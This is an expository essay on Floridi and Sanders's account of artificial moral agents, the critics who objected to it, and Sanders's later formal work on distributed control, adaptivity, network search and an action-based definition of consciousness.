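An undated University of Hertfordshire page lists 716 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, for Floridi and Sanders's paper on moral agents. Many early replies came from computer ethicists who feared that the paper would make it too easy for designers to escape responsibility.

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) use levels of abstraction to argue against the conclusion that an artificial agent can be a moral agent. They compare the user's level with the designer's, where the table that controls the agent's behaviour is visible. If the agent can't modify its table, they argue, it isn't a moral agent and the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. Even if it can rewrite the whole table, they argue, the designer still bears strong responsibility because the designer chose to build an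 agent that could do so. Menace's beads change with experience, for example, but a person decided that a win should be rewarded with four beads.

Floridi and Sanders would answer that there may be no such person. Teams write most software, managers shape it, and much of it relies on ready-made components of uncertain origin. Programs on one system can also interact in ways that nobody could foresee. This makes it harder to find one culprit, but someone may still be responsible. A company that sells a program knows that it contains other people's components and can decide how thoroughly to test them. Floridi and Sanders also count organisations as agents, so their theory can apply to the company as well as the program.

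In "Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents" (2006), Deborah Johnson argues that computers aren't moral agents because they are human artefacts and never form intentions of their own to act. But she thinks they are part of moral action rather than neutral tools, because designers build purposes into them, and these purposes combine with the user's to produce an action.

In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Miller (2008) call the 2004 paper "seminal" but argue that its method of levels of abstraction can't settle whether a computer is a moral agent, because people choose the level. They add that a level which hides the people behind the system can be dangerous. When discussing responsibility, they argue, we should describe computers in ways that keep them connected to the people who create and deploy them.

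The best reply is that a gradient can include both descriptions. An inquiry into a hospital death might use one level to find that the monitoring program gave the wrong alarm, and another to find out who approved the program. The method allows and even encourages this, since everyone has to declare a level, but it doesn't require anyone to look at the second level. Floridi and Sanders list it as an advantage of their view that we can stop the regress of looking for a responsible individual, which is what worries Johnson and Miller. The critics seem right on this point, because if an inquiry stops once it has identified the program, the hospital may go on buying from the same supplier.

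### Does a moral agent have to be conscious?

Kenneth Himma's "Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency" (2009) returns to the standard account, on which a moral agent can choose freely and knows right from wrong. He argues that both conditions require consciousness, the capacity for inner experience such as pain, so artificial moral agents are possible only if machines could be conscious.

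Much of the disagreement is about words. Himma uses "moral agent" to mean an agent that is answerable for what it does, and Floridi and Sanders already agree that a program isn't. They add that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would still count people as sources of good and harm if they were zombies with no feelings or intentions. An earthquake is also a source of harm, but on their account a program differs from it by meeting the three criteria. They never quite explain why one of these, adaptability, should matter morally. One possible reason is that an adaptive program may come to do things that nobody specified.

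Organisations are a harder case for Himma. A company has plans and can break promises, and we blame it as a company, although few people think it feels anything. In the preface to *The Ethics of Information* (2013), Floridi suggests that there is probably more moral agency in governments, companies and other groups than in the lives of millions of individuals. Himma could reply that a company, unlike a program, has conscious people in it who can understand a reproach and act on it. Floridi kept a chapter on "mindless morality" in the same book, but he also holds there that humans are the only known beings who can understand meaning.

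Language models have revived the dispute. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that responsibility requires an agent to stand behind its actions as its own commitments. A language model picks its words partly at random from probabilities learned from data, and in his view this variation is neither choice nor authorship. His argument counts against one reply in the 2004 paper, where Floridi and Sanders say that artificial agents are free in the sense that they are nondeterministic and could have acted differently. Menace could have acted differently only in the sense that its operator could have drawn another bead. The objection doesn't undermine their distinction between source and responsibility, which doesn't need the program to be free.

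Others still base their criteria on what a system does. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) accepts that language models have no free will and instead requires "functional autonomy", the ability to carry out complex moral tasks, keep to ethical objectives and adapt to new situations without constant human oversight. This is a far stricter test than changing state without a stimulus, and Menace would fail it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps to the older usage and defines moral agency as the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's conduct. This definition reconnects moral agency with responsibility, which the 2004 paper tried to separate.

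The 2004 criteria apply to a language model much as they do to the matchboxes. Suppose training has ended and the numbers that determine the model's answers no longer change. A user asks a question, corrects the answer, asks again and gets a better one. At a level that records only each question and its answer, the model seems to have changed its rules. At a level that includes the whole conversation, the model has applied one fixed rule to a longer text. The model is therefore adaptable at the first level but not at the second, even though its answers are the same.

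## Later research on adaptive and conscious agents

After the paper on moral agents, Sanders studied agents mainly as systems to specify, build and prove correct. *Dynamics of Control* (Sanders and Turilli, 2007) examines multi-agent systems, in which many agents act partly on their own. The paper lists the United Nations University's address in Macau, so Sanders had probably moved there by June 2007.

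Sanders and Turilli's main idea is the *ambit* of an action, which measures how widely the action is distributed among the agents, regardless of what it does. For example, a payment that three programs must approve is more distributed than one that a single program can make. They distinguish a view of the whole system's behaviour from a view of each agent's, and use ambits to derive the agents' view step by step, as in formal methods. They wanted the method to work for systems that rearrange themselves while running. The paper closes by discussing what these ideas could add to the ethics of systems of artificial agents.

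### Emergence and refinement

Deriving the agents from the system is harder when the desired behaviour is *emergent*, meaning that it arises from how the agents interact. For example, ants find short routes to food although no ant has a map. In their position paper *Emergent Properties Do Not Refine*, Polack and Stepney describe the problem as a break between the global description of a system and the local descriptions of its parts. The global description might be "the ants take a short route" and the local one "follow the strongest scent". Refinement should lead from one to the other, but there is no obvious series of steps between them.

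Graeme Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, became one of Sanders's main co-authors. In *Formal Development of Self-organising Systems* (2009), Smith and Sanders hold that the usual top-down method works satisfactorily even for self-organising systems. Their later papers include "Emergence and refinement" (2012) and "Using conventional reasoning techniques for self-organising systems" (2012).

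An algorithm that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1974 shows how this can work. Three machines, A, B and C, stand in a ring and share a printer. Only a machine with a token may print, and there should be exactly one token. Each machine stores 0, 1 or 2 and can read only the number stored by the machine before it.

- A has a token when its number equals C's. To pass the token on, A adds 1 to its number (going from 2 back to 0).
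- B has a token when its number differs from A's, and C has one when its number differs from B's. To pass the token on, they copy the number they read.

If the numbers start at (0, 0, 0), only A has a token. A's move gives (1, 0, 0), and now only B has one. B's move gives (1, 1, 0), C's gives (1, 1, 1), and the token is back at A.

No machine can check that there is only one token, because none can read all three numbers. We can prove it by treating the three numbers as a single state. We match "A has the token" with (n, n, n), "B has it" with (n + 1, n, n) and "C has it" with (n + 1, n + 1, n). Every move then takes a matching state to the next matching state, so this is a simulation, and the ring refines the specification "the token goes round". On this view, emergence makes the simulation hard to find but does not rule out refinement. For thousands of ants, the simulation could be very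 hard to find.

### What it means to adapt

Dijkstra's ring also recovers from faults, and Sanders and Smith used this kind of recovery to define adaptivity. In *Reasoning About Adaptivity of Agents and Multi-agent Systems* (2012), Smith, Sanders and Winter define adaptivity relative to a particular disturbance and measure it by the number of actions the system needs to adapt.

*Designing Adaptive Systems Using Teleo-Reactive Agents* (Smith, Sanders and Winter, 2014) calls a state *legitimate* if the system behaves as intended in it. The system's own actions never take it out of its legitimate states, but an external action, such as a virus or the failure of one agent, can. The system is adaptive to that external action if it always returns to a legitimate state in a finite number of its own actions, provided the external action doesn't happen again.

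If a memory fault changes B's number so that (0, 0, 0) becomes (0, 2, 0), all three machines have a token. If B moves first, the state returns to (0, 0, 0). If C moves first, the state is (0, 2, 2) and only B has a token. If A moves first, the state is (1, 2, 0), where B and C both have tokens, and whichever of them moves next leaves only one token in the ring. The ring therefore adapts to this fault in at most two actions.

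In the 2004 paper, the matchbox machine Menace no longer counted as adaptable once an observer could see its beads. Smith and colleagues start from the same difficulty, noting that any program, even one that learns, is a fixed state machine at some level of abstraction, so its change of behaviour is "illusory". They therefore judge adaptivity by whether the system recovers. This seems a clear improvement, because reading the ring's code doesn't make the ring any less adaptive.

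However, someone still has to decide which states are legitimate. Smith and colleagues also want the definition to cover machine learning, where the start of training counts as the external action and the legitimate states are those in which the system classifies approximately correctly. Menace would probably fail the test because of the word "always", even though it learns well in practice, since it draws its beads at random and could in principle be unlucky for ever.

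They design adaptive systems using the teleo-reactive agents of the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, which keep working towards a goal as their surroundings change. Each agent has an ordered list of rules and keeps applying the first one whose condition holds. A robot's list might be "if at the charger, stop; if facing the charger, go forward; otherwise, turn". If someone moves the robot so that it faces away from the charger, it starts turning again, without needing a special rule for being moved.

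### How an agent should search a network

The same Australian grant also funded *A macro-level model for investigating the effect of directional bias on network coverage* (2014), a study of how a very simple agent should move. The agent is a program that searches a sensor network without a map. It can hop at random from node to node, but this wastes time because it often returns to nodes it has already visited. Smith, Sanders and Li asked whether it should keep roughly to its current heading, as ants tend to do.

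Their networks are square grids from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15 nodes, with opposite edges joined so that every node has eight neighbours. A random walker moves to each neighbour with probability 1/8. A biased walker keeps its direction with probability p, called the bias, and otherwise turns 45 degrees to the left or right, each with probability (1 − p)/2.

An earlier study by Fink and colleagues averaged 500 simulated runs for each way of moving, at one network size and one bias. Smith and colleagues calculate the result directly with a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. The state is the walker's node and direction, so a 15 × 15 grid has 1,800 states. Every node looks the same, so the probability that step k reaches a new node equals the probability that the walker hasn't returned to its starting node within k steps. The sum of these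 probabilities is the expected number of nodes visited, and the "coverage time" is the step at which this number reaches 99% of the network's nodes.

A moderate bias helps, especially in larger networks. At a bias of 0.5, the improvement over a random walk is less than 20% on the 5 × 5 grid and around 40% on the 15 × 15 grid. The biased walk is slower than a random one above a *cross-over bias* of about 0.74 on the smaller grid and 0.93 on the larger. The likely reason is that a walker that goes straight on a 5 × 5 grid is back where it started after five steps.

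The best bias was 0, where the walker turns at every step. Smith and colleagues hadn't expected this, since animals usually have a strong bias. They suggest that animals cover much larger areas, where the cross-over bias would be higher. Fink and colleagues had also found that a strong bias helps on a 100 × 100 grid.

They had also watched ants and seen them sometimes change direction at random. Making one step in five random, on average, reduces the delay caused by a badly chosen bias. On the 5 × 5 grid, it cuts the coverage time at a bias of 0.95 from around 470 steps to about 158, but raises it at a bias of 0 from around 55 to 70.

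The value of a bias also depends on the task. *Accelerating Network-Agent Dispersion* (2026) deals with agents that must spread out over a network. On a line of five nodes, directional bias alone changed dispersion time by less than half a percent. When agents could claim nodes as territory, the bias made dispersion significantly faster in some cases.

### Consciousness as a fresh choice

Sanders's most recent papers on agents are with Yifeng Chen of Peking University, with whom he had been writing about parallel programs since 2001. dblp lists four on consciousness, from "A Modal Approach to Consciousness of Agents" (2022) to "The Evolving Conscious Agent, I" (2024).

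Modal logic adds operators to ordinary logic that qualify a statement, such as "necessarily" or "Ann knows that". These operators can be nested, as in "Ann knows that Bob doesn't know that it is raining". Chen and Sanders use "agent a is aware of" as such an operator. At first they defined consciousness as awareness of awareness, and assigned a strength that fades with time to each thing an agent might be aware of. A 2023 article on social agents extended this to empathy and applied it to the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to work out that Sally will look for a marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it.

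Chen and Sanders (2023), in *Consciousness by Degree*, dropped the strengths because any choice of numbers seemed arbitrary. They count actions instead:

- An agent is *aware* of something that makes possible an action the agent at least partly controls. The degree of awareness is the number of such actions.
- An agent is *conscious* of something that makes possible a *fresh* action, one that wasn't possible a moment before. The degree of consciousness is the number of fresh actions.

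Their main example is a family dog that can sleep, bark or drink. When its owner takes the lead off the peg, the dog can also go for a walk, an action that it and its owner both partly control. The lead has made one action possible, so the dog is aware of the lead to degree 1. Because that action is newly possible, the dog is also conscious of the lead to degree 1. A moment later the walk is still possible but no longer new, so the degree of consciousness falls to 0 while the degree of awareness stays at 1. Chen and Sanders explain habit in the same way. The dog's owner is conscious of taking the first steps of the walk, then stops being conscious of each step until, for example, tripping on a paving stone.

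The formula for awareness doesn't quite match this. Write Am(a, t) for the set of actions that agent a at least partly controls at time t. (This is the ambit again, though it now belongs to an agent.) Chen and Sanders define awareness of a feature f as

f is true at t, and some action in Am(a, t) is possible at t.

The formula does not require f to make the action possible. By this formula, the dog is aware of the lead to degree 4, because it can also sleep, bark and drink. In another part of the story, the dog hears a passer-by whom the parents can't hear. The passer-by is there and the parents can do many things, so by the formula they are aware of the passer-by too. The formula for consciousness has the same gap. One repair would be to count only actions that would be impossible without f.

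Chen and Sanders also apply the definitions to a living cell. They suppose that it has 15 mitochondria (which supply energy), 20 channels that import molecules, 20 that export them and 25 other mechanisms, each with one possible action. It is then aware of its internal activity to degree 80, but not conscious of it, because none of these actions is fresh. (The total is a joke. They wrote the paper for the 80th birthday of He Jifeng, Sanders's co-author on data refinement.)

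The result for consciousness depends on the level of detail, as Menace's adaptability did. In their own model, an import channel can release a molecule into the cell only after docking it. If we count docking and releasing as separate actions, the release is fresh each time, and the cell is conscious after all.

### Felt experience and artificial agents

Chen and Sanders make no claim about felt experience. They set aside the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that an agent is conscious if there is something it is like to be that agent. They want claims that observation could refute, and they regard the claim that a dog wagging its tail is happy as a matter of belief. They call their definitions heuristics, and hope to find enough laws of consciousness to characterise it, or at least to rule it out for some agents.

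The heuristic does not match what people usually mean by consciousness. It can miss conscious experiences, since someone with a steady toothache is conscious of the pain but may have no fresh actions. It also implies that a vending machine is conscious of a coin, because the coin allows it to release a drink. The heuristic works better as a measure of when something new changes an agent's options. It is consistent with the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's proposal that people are conscious of whatever they can report, since Chen and Sanders count such a report as a fresh action.

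They mention language models as a reason for wanting criteria, but don't say whether any model meets them. Their heuristic doesn't settle this either, because the result depends on how the model's actions are described. A question makes a new action possible if the action is "answer this question", but not if it is "choose the next word", since the model chooses from the same vocabulary every time.

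Like the 2004 criteria for agency, Chen and Sanders's work doesn't rely on mental states. Floridi and Sanders left consciousness out of those criteria, while Chen and Sanders keep the word but redefine it in terms of possible actions. Their definition doesn't answer Kenneth Himma's argument that a moral agent must be conscious, because by consciousness he meant inner experience.

The two accounts also differ on what an agent is. Chen and Sanders define it as any part of a system that at least partly controls an action. This definition handles rocks well. The 2004 account counted a rock as interactive if it was observed eroding over centuries, but a rock doesn't control its erosion, so for Chen and Sanders it isn't an agent. However, they don't explain how to determine what controls an action, and they count a species as an agent because it partly controls its own DNA. Most biologists would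 probably say that nothing controls a species' DNA in that sense.

*Consciousness by Degree* cites *Dynamics of Control* as the source of the ambit, but cites neither Floridi nor any of the joint ethics papers.
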